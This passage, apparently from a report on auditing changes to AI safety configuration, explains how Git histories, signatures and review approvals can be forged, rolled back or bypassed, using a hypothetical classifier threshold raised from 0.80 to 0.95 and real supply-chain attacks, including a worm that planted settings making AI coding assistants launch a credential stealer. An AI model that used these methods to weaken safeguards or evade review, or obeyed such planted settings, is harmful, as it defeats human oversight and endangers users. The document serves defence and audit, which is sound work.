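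In a teleport attack, the attacker makes a branch point to a commit from somewhere else. For example, Ana may have signed a commit that sets the threshold to 0.99 on an experimental branch, for a test with no real users. The attacker makes the main branch point to that commit. An engineer then downloads the main branch, merges it with their own work in progress and uploads the result, as engineers do every day. This honest merge makes the test setting part of the main history, and nothing in the commits reveals the attack.

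Tags, the names that mark releases, have the same weakness. The attacker can make the name of release 1.1 point to the signed tag for the vulnerable release 1.0, and Git's signature check will succeed because the old tag is genuine. The attacker can also delete a reference, which can hide a whole branch or release from anyone who doesn't already have a copy.

Torres-Arias and colleagues also describe attacks that don't require control of the server. Somebody could intercept the traffic between a developer and the server, or a dishonest developer could change a reference locally and upload it without signing anything. The researchers assume that the attacker wants to avoid notice, and they set aside permanent splits in a repository because colleagues who talk to each other would soon discover them. That is reasonable for a team of programmers, but less reassuring for safety configuration if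 a deployment server downloads one branch automatically and nobody compares it with other copies.

Temporary withholding is the hardest case to reconstruct. A server could hide Ana's April commit from the deployment system for a day and then release it. Users would spend another day under the old threshold, but the final history would be identical to the one an honest server would have produced.

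Writing the branch name into each commit would not solve the problem, because in a rollback the old commit did belong to the branch. Adding a new branch name to an old commit would also change its identifier and that of every later commit. Since version 2.2, Git has offered push certificates, in which a developer who is uploading changes signs a statement of where a reference should point. Torres-Arias and colleagues report that few people used them, because somebody has to fetch and check them outside Git's normal workflow. The researchers proposed a shared, signed log of reference changes instead.

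### Revoked keys and departed staff

If Ana leaves in June and the company revokes her key, her March commit should not become suspect. GitHub handles this by checking a signature once, when the commit arrives, and storing the result with the time of the check. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) explains that the commit stays marked as verified even if the owner later revokes the key or leaves the organisation.

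The same policy works badly after a theft. If a thief copied Ana's key in February and the company found out in April, the thief's commits from March would keep their badges, because GitHub doesn't recheck them. An auditor would have to treat everything signed with that key after the theft as doubtful, including Ana's own work. The auditor should sort the commits by the time GitHub verified them, because the thief could have backdated commits to January. For commits older than the feature, even that time may be misleading, since GitHub creates the record at its next check rather than at the original upload.

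People who verify signatures on their own computers have the opposite problem. If they delete Ana's public key when she leaves, they can no longer check any of her commits, so they need to keep it, along with the dates between which the company trusted it. Torres-Arias and colleagues suggest storing this in the repository as signed entries that add or revoke keys, starting from one core developer. Under their scheme, any developer on the list can add others, so a dishonest one could add an accomplice, but the entry would carry the dishonest developer's signature.

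### The move from SHA-1 to SHA-256

All of this depends on the hash function, and most repositories still use SHA-1, which Git adopted in 2005. SHA-1 produces a 160-bit output, so finding two inputs with the same hash should take about 2⁸⁰ operations. Git's documentation lists an attack from 2020 that needs about 2⁶³, roughly 130,000 times fewer. Chacon (2026) estimates in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that a deliberate collision costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

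A collision would let a dishonest engineer prepare two versions of a file with the same hash, one harmless and one not. Ben would review the harmless version, Ana would sign it, and the engineer would swap in the other without invalidating the signature. But the engineer would have to create both files in advance, because the known attacks can't match a file that somebody else has already written, which is a much harder problem. The attacks also need room for random-looking data, which would stand out in a settings file with one number on each line. Git has used a hardened version of SHA-1 since 2017 that detects known attacks. For Ana's threshold, a stolen key or a moved branch is far more likely than a collision.

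Git 3.0 will make SHA-256, which is stronger than SHA-1, the default for new repositories. Chacon thinks the change will take up a lot of everyone's time for almost no practical benefit, but Git's developers expect attacks on SHA-1 to improve and want to be ready. Progress has been slow. *When should we release Git 3.0?* (carlson, 2025) estimated that making old and new repositories work together would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 existed. Corbet (2025) reported in October that the project was aiming for a release in 2026.

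Git 3.0 still had no official release date by September 2026. GitHub and Bitbucket did not support SHA-256 repositories, and GitLab's support was experimental, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*. Nesbitt reports that version 2.98 is the third-to-last release before 3.0, according to the release notes for the December preview. At about four releases a year, that suggests 3.0 will come out in 2027.

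The change will not strengthen Ana's existing signature. Git's transition plan lists automatically improving old SHA-1 signatures as a non-goal. The change also will not prevent Ginesin's twins, which don't depend on any weakness in the hash.

### Ana's commit and the five questions

An auditor can compare the snapshot in Ana's signed commit with the parent's and see that one line changed, from 0.80 to 0.95. The signature shows that somebody used Ana's key, which is good evidence that she made the change, provided the key list is right and nobody else could use her computer.

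For the third question, the commit gives a time of 13:50 on 3 March, which comes only from Ana's own machine. GitHub's verification record could confirm that the commit existed by the time she uploaded it. Neither records 14:40, when the threshold took effect.

The commit cannot contain Ben's approval, because Ana finished it before he read it. If he merges it with GitHub's button, the merge commit may have his name and GitHub's signature. That is evidence that his account merged the change, but he could have merged it without reading it. The commit also cannot answer the fifth question, because it and its signature would be the same if the servers had ignored the new value and kept blocking at 0.80 for another week.

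## How has source history been forged?

Attackers have already exploited several of these gaps. In 2021 somebody added a backdoor to the PHP programming language under the names of two of its best-known developers. In May and June 2026, attackers uploaded thousands of commits to GitHub under the names of automated accounts, and pointed a popular tool's release tags at their own code. The attackers wanted access to other people's computers, or credentials such as passwords and tokens, and there is no sign that they touched an AI safeguard. Their methods would also work on a settings file, but the ways people caught these attacks might not work there.

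### Two typo fixes in PHP

On 28 March 2021, a commit under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, arrived on the Git server that PHP's developers ran to host the official source code. Its message described a typo fix, but it added eleven lines that would have let an attacker run code on any website using that version. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) shows that Lerdorf's name appeared as author, as committer and in a "Signed-off-by" line. CNCF TAG Security's *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server* cites a figure of about 79% for the share of websites running PHP in 2021.

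Nikita Popov, one of the main maintainers, spotted the commit and undid it. About seven hours later a second commit, this time in Popov's name, restored the backdoor, and another maintainer removed it again. Based on the server log and the repair times in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident*, the first commit lasted about 5 hours 20 minutes and the second about 1 hour 40 minutes. No release contained the backdoor. PHP.Watch and several maintainers used their own copies of the repository to confirm that nobody had rewritten the older history.

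It took another nine days to work out how the commits had got in. Popov first assumed that somebody had taken over Lerdorf's account, so he revoked its access. He later realised he had no particular reason to suspect that account, since anyone with write access to the repository could have committed under Lerdorf's name. After the second commit, he checked the logs of gitolite, the program that controlled access to the server. They listed every neighbouring commit but neither of the malicious ones, so it looked as if somebody had broken into the server itself.

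On 6 April, in an update to PHP's developers, Popov withdrew that explanation. He hadn't known that the server also let users upload changes with a password. Gitolite kept no record of those uploads, but the web server did. Its log showed successful logins under Lerdorf's and Popov's usernames, after a few wrong guesses at the usernames. Popov thought the user database might have leaked, although he couldn't explain why somebody who had it would need to guess. A company could make the same mistake with safety configuration if engineers can change a threshold through both the repository and an administration page, and the investigator knows of only one log.

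The developers moved the official repository to GitHub and gave write access only to members of PHP's organisation there, who had to use two-factor login. They encouraged commit signing but did not require it. Two-factor login would probably have stopped this attacker, who seems to have had only passwords. Required signatures would probably have worked too, because there is no evidence that the attacker had either maintainer's signing key. A rule that a second maintainer must approve each change would have given less protection than it seems to, because the attacker logged in as two maintainers within a day.

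### Megalodon's invented bots

On 18 May 2026, an automated campaign called Megalodon added 5,718 commits to 5,561 GitHub repositories between 11:36 and 17:48 UTC. The commits changed workflow files, the instructions that GitHub follows to build and test a project automatically, so that a later run would send the project's credentials to the attacker. The security company SafeDep, quoted by The Hacker News, found that the attacker rotated through four invented author names, such as "build-bot" and "ci-bot", and seven commit messages about routine maintenance. The attacker uploaded the commits with stolen access tokens, which let a program act for a user without a password, or deploy keys, which give a machine access to a repository.

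The Megalodon campaign seems to have been discovered through a package scan, not because anyone questioned the commits' authors. SafeDep's scanner found hidden scripts inside otherwise clean files in a package from Tiledesk, a customer-chat platform, according to Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours*. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that the maintainer had unknowingly published poisoned versions between 19 and 21 May. SafeDep traced the script back to a commit by "build-bot". The public malware record for the package, OSV's *MAL-2026-4228* (2026), dates from 21 May, three days after the commits. The commit was still on Tiledesk's main branch when SafeDep published its findings, according to CSO Online's *GitHub Actions abused by Megalodon attack to slip malicious commits*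 (2026).

Another security company, StepSecurity, considers required review the main control against such an attack. The attacker wrote directly to branches that did not require review, so no second person had to look at the new workflow.

Several reports also say that the attacker backdated the commits to 17 September 2001, which is probably a misreading of Git's patch format. When Git exports a commit as a patch for email, it puts that date in the first line of every file as a format marker, as Git's documentation explains, and gives the real date further down. SafeDep's dates for the commits all fall on 18 May 2026. OX Security's *Megalodon* repeats the 2001 date, and Phoenix Security's *MEGALODON_CI* relies on it in advising companies to search for workflow changes dated before 2002. If SafeDep's dates are right, a company that ran this search would have found nothing and might have wrongly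 concluded that it was safe.

The credentials probably came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens from a computer. The security firm Hudson Rock checked 978 usernames linked to affected repositories and matched 331 of them to infected machines. It found more matches through email addresses. Matching a third of the usernames is strong evidence that infostealers were a major source, but it doesn't prove Hudson Rock's conclusion that they were the only one.

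### Moved tags at actions-cool

That same evening, an attacker falsified releases instead of adding commits to a branch. The actions-cool project publishes GitHub Actions, small programs that other projects run in their workflows. A project usually requests an action by a version tag, such as v3. *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (Sharma, 2026) lists 53 malicious commits, all created within 3 minutes and 16 seconds. The attacker pointed each of issues-helper's 53 tags at a different one of these commits, and did the same to all 15 tags of a second action. Any workflow that requested v3 on its next run would receive code that read credentials from memory and sent them to the attacker.

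Each commit had a message in the maintainer's usual style, announcing a build of the right version. But none belonged to any branch, and GitHub showed a warning about this to anyone who opened one. Such a commit is known as an imposter commit. According to The Hacker News, it usually exists only in a fork, a copy of the project under the attacker's control. GitHub shares stored commits between a project and its forks, so a commit from a fork can appear under the original project's web address (ramimac.me).

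Sharma's company, StepSecurity, published its warning on the day of the attack. In a test run, the action had read the memory of the process that holds the workflow's secrets and contacted an unfamiliar address. GitHub disabled the repository. At first, researchers did not know how the attacker had gained the ability to move tags.

Projects that had specified the action by a trusted commit's full hash were safe. Signatures would have given less protection, because checking the new commits against the maintainer's key might have exposed this fraud but not a tag moved back to an old, genuine release. A rule against moving release tags would block both attacks, unless the attacker could also switch off the rule. A company faces the same risk if its servers fetch their thresholds from whichever commit has the tag "current". It should record the commit's hash at each fetch, since the tag may point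 elsewhere by the time an auditor looks.

### Miasma and the false automation account

In *The Bot That Never Was*, Florescu (2026) describes how a worm (a self-spreading program) that researchers call Miasma added a malicious commit to five of his open-source projects within 49 seconds on the night of 3 June 2026. The commit's stated author was github-actions, the name of GitHub's own automation account, and its message was about updating dependencies. It contained a program for stealing credentials, and settings that would make code editors and AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, start that program when somebody opened the project.

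Florescu treats the missing signature as proof that the named author was false, because GitHub signs the commits it makes itself. It is not quite proof, since a workflow can also make an unsigned commit with ordinary Git. His better evidence is that his only workflow had read-only access to the repository's files, so it could not have written the commit. The missing signature did not stand out because he doesn't normally sign his own commits either.

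He noticed the attack the next morning. About five and a half hours after the commits, GitHub had emailed him to say that his password had changed. He found himself locked out, looked at his projects and saw the commits. He suspects that GitHub changed the password in response to the attack, but he could no longer open the account's security log to check. On 6 June, anyone could still download the malicious file.

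He could not establish which credential the worm had used either. Weeks earlier he had wiped and reinstalled both of his laptops as a precaution, which gave him new credentials but did not cancel any that a thief had already copied. In June, GitHub began letting enterprise customers revoke all of a user's credentials at once. This would stop a thief from using a stolen token, but only if someone suspected the theft first.

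The worm also reached Microsoft, and GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft told reporters that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it looked for malicious content, and it restored some of them after review (Security Affairs, *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories*). The worm may therefore not have altered all 73, but it did alter durabletask, which has the clearest example of a false date. Pires, Zi and colleagues found that a commit made there on 5 June 2026 displayed the date 9 March 2020 (*Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*).

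Florescu cites researchers who believe the attacker used a real contributor's stolen token and placed the commit on a dormant branch, where an old date would look natural. GitHub's record of the upload would expose the false date.

### False names and stolen credentials

The attackers could have falsified every text field in their commits, but most of them left the dates alone.

| Incident | Author name | Date | Reference | Account |
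|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | Two real maintainers | Accurate to about a minute for the first commit | New commits on the main branch | The same two maintainers', using their passwords |
| Megalodon | Four invented bots | Probably accurate | New commits on branches without required review | Stolen tokens or deploy keys |
| actions-cool | Not reported | Apparently accurate | 68 release tags moved across two actions | Unknown |
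| Miasma, Florescu's projects | GitHub's automation account | Apparently accurate | New commits in five repositories | Unknown, probably a stolen token |
| Miasma, Microsoft's durabletask | Not reported | Six years too early | New commit, reportedly on a dormant branch | Reportedly a contributor's, using a stolen token |

The attackers often used both false names, which mislead people who read the history, and stolen credentials, which get the server to accept a commit. The two need different defences. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (2025) demonstrates three ways to manipulate GitHub projects and profiles using author names that anyone can type. If a branch accepts only commits with a valid signature from an approved key, an attacker without such a key can't get a commit accepted by typing Lerdorf's name. This rule would have blocked Florescu's five unsigned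 commits. It would probably have blocked Megalodon's too, because the attacker uploaded them with tokens and deploy keys, which can't be used to sign as somebody else.

Required signatures are less reliable against stolen credentials because the thief may be able to get a signature too. Florescu found that Miasma could create commits through GitHub's API. GitHub signs these as it signs edits made in a browser, so a branch that requires signatures would normally accept them. The worm did not use this method on him. Megalodon collected SSH private keys, which some engineers use to sign their commits. Keeping a signing key on a hardware device protects it against copying, but a branch would also have to reject GitHub's own signatures to block the commits GitHub signs through its API.

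This difference affects whom an investigator blames. If a threshold change appears under Ana's name with no signature, the investigator should start with the account that uploaded it. A valid signature shifts suspicion to her. If malware used her key and then deleted itself from her laptop, she may find it harder to clear herself than if the change had been unsigned.

### From malicious code to a weaker threshold

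Most of the methods that caught these attackers would have missed Ana's change from 0.80 to 0.95. SafeDep's scanner found hidden scripts, and StepSecurity's software recorded a program reading memory and contacting a strange address. Ana's change adds no script and makes no network connection, and the new threshold is a valid number where the software expects one. The speed of the attacks was also suspicious, because no person makes 53 commits in just over three minutes, but weakening one safeguard takes only one commit.

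The PHP attack is the closest precedent, since the attackers made a small edit with a dull message and colleagues caught it by reading it. But the message claimed to fix a typo, which the edit didn't do, and PHP.Watch remarked that the edit was barely disguised. If a thief raised Ana's threshold "to cut false positives", the message would describe the edit accurately. Ben could object only if he knew how many harmful requests scored between the old and new thresholds. He also might not look closely. StepSecurity observes, without giving figures, that workflow files get much less security scrutiny than application code, and a file of thresholds could easily have the same problem.

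A company can build a substitute for the malware scanner by keeping a fixed set of requests with known classifier scores and comparing the results under the old and new thresholds. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 stored harmful requests score at least 0.80 but less than 0.95. The check would report 40 new misses before anyone merged the change, and Ben could weigh that number against the promised drop in false positives. The check would also flag many honest changes, and it could not identify who was behind the edit.

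Private repositories make some of this easier. If only eight people can edit the safety configuration, a manager can ask all of them about a strange commit in one afternoon and compare their answers with the login records. An employer can also require hardware keys and review, whereas volunteer maintainers may worry that such rules would drive contributors away. But private repositories can still be breached. Florescu recounts that attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories in May 2026 after an employee installed a poisoned editor extension. The Hacker News lists OpenAI and Mistral AI among the earlier victims of TeamPCP, the group it blames for that breach. There is no public evidence that the group altered anyone's safeguards, but a thief who can read a private repository may have found a credential that also gives write access.

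Private repositories also exclude the people who did much of the detecting. SafeDep could count Megalodon's commits across thousands of unrelated projects because those projects were public, and PHP's developers could compare copies that the server's administrators did not control. In a private repository, only the company can search for an odd commit, and it may not want to publish what it finds. The precedents are therefore more useful to a company defending itself against outsiders than to an auditor who suspects the company.

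Some of the defences introduced after these attacks would also work well for thresholds. GitHub reports that since May, maintainers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can require a person to approve each release with a second login factor, even if an automated system already has permission to publish. Since July, GitHub's update tool has waited three days before proposing a new package version, except for security fixes. A company could likewise delay any increase in a blocking threshold for a day while letting engineers lower one immediately. A thief could still lower the threshold to zero, but the service would then block every request, and users would complain within minutes.

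## How can a record show who approved a change?

A company can usually prove who wrote a change more easily than who approved it. Ana's signature is part of her commit, so everyone who copies the repository gets it. When Ben approves the change, the hosting platform adds a row to its own database, but Ben doesn't sign that row and Git doesn't copy it. An auditor who doubts the approval has to rely on the platform's record.

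*Towards verifiable web-based code review systems*, by Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues, describes how somebody who controls the server could alter that database to raise a reviewer's score, delete an objection, or count an approval from a person who had no right to give one. They could also edit a settings file that keeps chosen files out of the comparison that reviewers see. If that file excluded Ana's thresholds, Ben could approve the rest of her change without seeing 0.95. Yelgundhalli and colleagues add a simpler trick, in which the platform falsely reports to each developer that somebody else approved the change, so Ben and Carla would each think the other had approved it.

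### Switching the rule off

An administrator can merge an unapproved change without tampering with the database. Suppose Carla administers the repository, and the platform requires one approval for any change to the main branch. At 13:00 she switches the rule off, at 13:01 she merges a change that sets the threshold to 0.95, and at 13:02 she switches the rule back on. Anyone who checks the settings that afternoon will see that the main branch requires approval, but not that the rule was off when she merged the change.

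The platform's activity log should show both switches, so it would still expose her if the platform kept it honestly. But an auditor has to know to look there, and Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that platforms require the same privileges to view the full rules as to change them. An auditor checking the rule that protects a safeguard would therefore need the power to remove that rule. Most companies would sensibly refuse to grant that power and would provide a screenshot or an export instead, which is weaker evidence.

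Outsiders can gain the same powers. In 2018 an attacker took over the GitHub account of an administrator at Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, then removed every developer's access and uploaded malicious changes. xAI said the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt also bypassed a review process.

### What Ben's approval must bind

Signing an approval helps only if the signature covers the exact content approved. Suppose Ben signs the sentence "Ben approves change 212 to the main branch". Change 212 is a request on the hosting platform to which Ana can keep adding commits. At 14:05 it sets the threshold to 0.95. At 14:10 Ana uploads another commit that sets it to 0.99, and then she merges. Ben's signature still verifies because the sentence he signed hasn't changed. If Ben says in April that he approved 0.95 and Ana says he approved 0.99, the signed record will be consistent with both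 accounts.

If Ben had signed the hash of the files he reviewed, the auditor could compute the hash of what Ana merged and see that the two hashes differ. The content hash is the most important of the six items that the approval needs.

| Item | In Ben's approval | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Hash of the top folder, with the threshold at 0.95 | Ana attaches the approval to 0.99 |
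| Target branch | The main branch | Ana uses an approval for a test branch to change the setting for real users |
| Starting point | Identifier of the commit that the main branch pointed to beforehand | Somebody reuses the approval after the team has restored 0.80 |
| Policy version | Identifier of the review rules then in force | Nobody can tell whether Ben was allowed to approve, or whether one approval was enough |
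| Identity | Ben's key, on a list that matches keys to people | The approval could be anyone's |
| Time | 14:05 UTC on 3 March, with evidence from outside Ben's computer | Ben signs it in April, after an incident, and dates it 3 March |

A repository's owner can address the first problem by turning on a GitHub rule that cancels existing approvals when somebody adds a commit that changes the code. This would stop Ana from using Ben's earlier approval to merge 0.99. But the rule is optional, and an auditor has to trust that it was active that day and that GitHub applied it.

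### The four levels of the SLSA Source track

SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a project that publishes graded security requirements for software. Version 1.2 of its specification, released in November 2025, added a Source track for the writing, reviewing and storing of source code. (An older part, the Build track, covers what happens to the code afterwards.) SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

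1. Level 1 requires version control. Ana's threshold has to be in a system such as Git, where an auditor can refer to one exact version of it.
2. Level 2 requires a continuous history and provenance for every new version. The platform must record each change to a branch or tag, including who made it and when. A branch may move only to a commit that descends from its current one, which rules out the rollback attack on Ana's April repair.
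3. Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the organisation's own rules on the branches it chooses to protect, and to record which rules it enforced. A company could, for example, require its engineers to run the stored harmful requests against any new threshold.
4. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. They can be the author and a reviewer, such as Ana and Ben, or two reviewers.

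Level 4 includes two rules about what an approval covers. The first is that people must approve the final version. If Ana changes 0.95 to 0.99 during the review, Ben has to look again. The second is that an approval applies in one context, such as one branch of one repository. If Ben approves 0.99 for an experimental branch with no real users, Ana needs a new approval to move the same file to the main branch. (SLSA allows exceptions for well-understood automatic merges, such as cutting a release branch.)

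From Level 2 upwards, the platform must create the provenance when it updates the branch. A company that wrote up its March approvals in April, when an auditor asked for them, would not meet this requirement, but outsiders could detect this only with independent evidence of when the records were written.

To address rule-switching, SLSA has the platform track, for each control that an organisation claims, the version from which the control has applied without a break. If the company introduced two-person review on 10 January, its claim starts with the first change after that. When Carla merges her change at 13:01 on 3 March with the rule off, the claim lapses, and it can begin again only with the next version that the rule protects. An auditor who sees a start date of 3 March on a branch that has existed for years can ask why the claim starts so late.

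However, the auditor might not see that date. SLSA lets platforms issue a short signed summary of the level a version meets, but it mentions including the length of continuity only as a future idea. For a safeguard, the auditor should also ask for the detailed provenance.

As an exception to these rules, an organisation may give a "trusted robot", an automated program whose code no single person can influence, permanent permission to skip two-person review. SLSA's examples include programs that copy code from one repository to another. This is reasonable for routine copying, but it would be a serious gap if such a program imported thresholds from a repository with weaker rules. Ana could change the number there, and the robot would copy it into the protected branch without Ben's review.

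The other exception lets an organisation delete material from the history, without leaving a public record of what it was, if the law or somebody's privacy requires it. For instance, a filter rule might contain a private person's name. The organisation must document the removal process and how it tracks requests. SLSA recommends, but doesn't require, that it also log each removal and involve both an administrator and a second trusted person. The log may be private. Deleting one commit changes the identifiers of all later ones, so an auditor who finds that an old identifier no longer matches should ask for that log before assuming fraud.

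Level 4 would make it much harder for Ana to act alone and would expose Carla if the platform were honest, but it doesn't require Ben to sign anything. SLSA describes source provenance as a "statement of fact from the perspective of" the platform, and it leaves the format to each platform. A company that runs its own hosting platform could therefore reach Level 4 and still ask the auditor to trust its claim that Ben approved the change.

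### Signed reviews with SecureReview

Afzali and colleagues built SecureReview, a Chrome extension for GitHub and the code review system Gerrit, to remove this dependence on the platform. The project's owner signs the review policy, which lists the authorised reviewers' keys. If the server later lowers the number of required approvals or adds a reviewer, the signature on the policy no longer matches.

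When Ben approves Ana's change, the extension creates a "review unit" in his browser. The unit contains his rating, his comment if he wants to include it, his name and email address, and his signature. If uₙ is the signature on the nth review of a change, then

uₙ = Sign(kₙ, (uₙ₋₁, reviewₙ, nameₙ))

where kₙ is the reviewer's private key. Because each signature covers the previous one, nobody can delete a review from the middle of the sequence without breaking the next. The extension puts the unit into the message of a new commit on Ana's branch. This commit has the same files as hers, and Ben signs it. An auditor with a copy of the repository and the signed policy can then check every signature, follow the chain, and work out whether the reviews satisfied the policy.

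The formula leaves out the content hash. The hash is in Ben's commit, which he also signs, so his approval is safe as long as that commit is kept. But on GitHub the researchers recommend a squash merge, which drops Ben's commit from the main history, and the extension copies only the review units into the new commit's message. Ben's signature there covers a rating, a name and the previous reviewer's signature. If he was the first reviewer and left no comment, nothing in his review unit identifies Ana's change. Whoever does the merge could copy the unit into the commit for a different threshold, and Ben's signature would still verify.

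Afzali and colleagues trust the person who merges, so they don't try to stop this attack. That is a lot of trust for safety configuration, because the person who merges may well be Ana. A company could avoid the problem by using ordinary merges, which keep Ben's signed commit, or by adding the content hash to the review unit.

The chain also doesn't protect its most recent review. Suppose Ben approves a change at 14:05, then objects at 14:15. If a dishonest server discards the objection, the approval still passes every check. The researchers say that Ben would probably notice, and they suggest a signed log of reference changes for anyone who wants more certainty. SecureReview also assumes that the review policy never changes. It could support policy changes on GitHub only if GitHub kept every old version of the policy.

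Signing reviews adds little time or storage. In the researchers' tests on ten repositories, signing and storing a review took less than 0.7 seconds, and a merge with four reviews took at most about two seconds, not counting the time to upload the result. Each fully signed review added 572 bytes.

### Approvals and the reference log in gittuf

Yelgundhalli and colleagues designed gittuf, a free program that works alongside Git, to protect the rules, the approvals and the branch names together. It stores all three in the repository itself, so that they travel with every copy. For Ana's change it would work as follows:

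1. The repository's owners sign a policy. A first file names the owners and states how many of them must sign any change to it, for example two out of three. Other files contain the rules, such as "two of Ana, Ben and Carla must agree to any change to the main branch".
2. Ana prepares her commit and asks Ben to review it.
3. Ben signs an approval attestation. His software adds it to the repository and records this in the reference state log, an append-only list of signed entries in which each entry contains the hash of the one before.
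4. Ana merges her change and signs a new log entry stating that the main branch now points to the merged commit.
5. Colleagues, the deployment system or an auditor download the repository, including the log, and check the new entry against the policy.

Ben's attestation contains three values. If kB is his private key, it is

A = Sign(kB, (r, c₀, T₁))

where r is the name of the branch, c₀ is the identifier of the commit that the branch pointed to before the change, and T₁ is the hash of the top folder after it. To check the merge, the verifier finds the policy that was in force at that point in the log. It confirms that the main branch really did move from c₀, that the new commit's top folder has the hash T₁, and that both Ana's and Ben's keys are on the policy's list. If Ana signed the approval as well as the log entry, she would still be one signature short. As gittuf's design document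 from May 2025 specifies, the verifier ignores a second signature from the same key.

If Ana merges 0.99, the top folder's hash is no longer T₁ and the check fails. The value c₀ prevents a less obvious abuse, the reuse of an old approval. Suppose the team restores 0.80 with a new commit in April, and in May somebody wants 0.95 back without a review. The files are the same as they were before Ana's change, and Ben once approved a change from those files to 0.95. But the main branch now points to the April commit, whose identifier is not c₀, so his approval does not apply.

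Ben signs the hash of the folder instead of the commit's identifier because his software can predict which files the merge will produce, but the merge commit's identifier depends on details such as when the commit is created. Signing only the folder's hash means his approval doesn't cover the commit message. Ana could show him a frank description of the risk and then merge the same files with a message about tidying up. An auditor who wants to know what Ben believed he was approving would also need the discussion from the review.

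Carla's two-minute trick fails under this system because she can't change the policy without another owner's signature. If she persuades one to sign, the log contains both the weakened policy and the restored one, and everyone who downloads the repository gets both. Owners could also let the safety team manage the rules for the folder with the thresholds, without giving it any power over the rest of the repository.

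The log also limits what a dishonest hosting platform can do. If the platform hid Ana's log entry from everyone else, their next entries would not follow from hers, and her software would detect the mismatch. To cover this up, the platform would have to rewrite her colleagues' entries, which it can't do without their keys. It could still keep showing her an old copy in which her entry is the latest. The designers did not address this attack because developers talk to one another and would soon notice. A deployment server that downloads its thresholds automatically has no such check, so the company would have to compare the server's copy of the log with the engineers' copies.

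When a check fails, gittuf keeps the bad entry in its log. An authorised user adds an entry that revokes it, along with any later changes to the same branch, and then a new commit that restores the last valid files. A future auditor can see that the main branch contained an unapproved threshold of 0.95 for a while, and who repaired it. The unapproved threshold never goes live if the deployment system verifies the log before loading it. If only the engineers verify the log, the servers may already have been using the threshold by the time somebody notices.

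Of the six items in the table, gittuf is weakest on time. Its log proves the order of events, so an auditor can confirm that Ben's approval came before the merge. But the dates on the entries are no more reliable than those on commits, so the signers could still backdate the whole sequence if they all cooperated.

### Cost and adoption of gittuf

Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the overhead on the large public repositories of Git itself and of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. They wrote rules for each repository and created log entries for pushes (uploads of commits to the server) and merges. The Kubernetes rules protected the main branch and 30 folders, with just under 12,000 files and more than 2,400 contributors' keys. The extra data increased storage by 0.7% to 3.6%.

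The researchers then timed how long a laptop processor took to verify batches of 10 to 1,000 pushes. With only a rule for the main branch, Kubernetes pushes took less than 0.1 seconds each to verify on average. Adding the folder rules raised the average to between 0.29 and 0.59 seconds, depending on batch size. The description of the test mentions log entries but no approvals, so checking Ben's signature might add a little time.

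For a repository of safety settings with a few changes a day, this overhead is negligible. It would matter more to a company that merges as often as Anthropic did in September, at 30,000 merges a day. At the Kubernetes rates, each person or machine that checked everything would spend two and a half to five hours a day on it. The log could also become a bottleneck, because each entry must follow the latest one. A new entry would arrive about every three seconds, and engineers whose uploads collided would have to fetch the log and try again. Keeping safety configuration in its own small repository would avoid both problems.

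The researchers also compared the design with seven earlier attacks and concluded that it would have protected against all of them. They attribute the PHP attack to a compromised server, an explanation Popov later withdrew. Their conclusion still holds, because the attacker apparently had passwords but not signing keys. However, the analysis was theoretical, and nobody tested the design by attacking a working installation.

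Adoption of gittuf is at an early stage. The developers use it on gittuf's own repository and in some other open-source projects. The Open Source Security Foundation's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) reports that gittuf was in beta by June 2025, when the foundation promoted it to the second stage of its programme. The financial data company Bloomberg is running a pilot and, according to NJIT, has been extending it to larger and more varied teams.

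The main obstacle is that everyone who changes the repository has to use gittuf. If Ben uses gittuf and Ana uses plain Git, her uploads create no log entries, and somebody could move the branch unnoticed until the next gittuf user uploads to it. According to the design document, the program also didn't yet do everything in the specification. In May 2025 it did not automatically verify new log entries when it downloaded them, so users had to run the check themselves.

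A mistake in the policy can be just as damaging. The rules only restrict what they name, and gittuf accepts changes to everything else from any key. If the rules protect the main branch but the servers read their thresholds from a branch called "live", an unapproved change to "live" will pass verification. The policy doesn't show which branch the servers use, so the auditor has to find that out another way.

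### Careless reviewers, accomplices and second accounts

A valid approval shows that someone used Ben's key to approve a file, but not that Ben read it. Afzali and colleagues explicitly leave carelessness out of scope, and no signature scheme could address it. A good record can still expose a pattern. For example, if Ben approved 40 changes in ten minutes, an auditor can reasonably doubt that he thought about Ana's change.

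The company can also make it harder for the approver to sign without thinking. The review form could show a report of how the new threshold performs on the stored harmful requests, and his signed approval could include the report's hash. He could still ignore the results, but he couldn't later claim that nobody had told him about them. Yelgundhalli and colleagues mention test results as a possible extension of their attestations, although they had not built it.

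If Ana and Ben conspire, two-person review fails. The company can require approval from a third person, preferably from a team that doesn't benefit from fewer false positives. Each additional signature makes a conspiracy harder but slows urgent repairs. The company could reduce the delay by requiring three signatures to weaken a safeguard and only two to tighten it, though its software would have to detect which of these a change does.

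One person might also control two accounts. SLSA's list of threats describes somebody who proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from their main one. According to SLSA, the second account often belongs to a robot, meaning a program that may submit or approve changes. An engineer who maintains the robot can combine its permissions with their own. SLSA recommends that the organisation track everyone who can both review changes and control a robot, and either bar robots from contributing and reviewing or require more human reviews when they do.

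Cryptography does little to show whether two approvals came from different people. Gittuf ignores a second signature from the same key, but if one person has two keys listed under different names, it counts them as two people. Somebody has to compare the list of keys with a list of staff. This takes a few minutes for a team of eight and would be a sensible first step in any audit.

### AI agents as authors and reviewers

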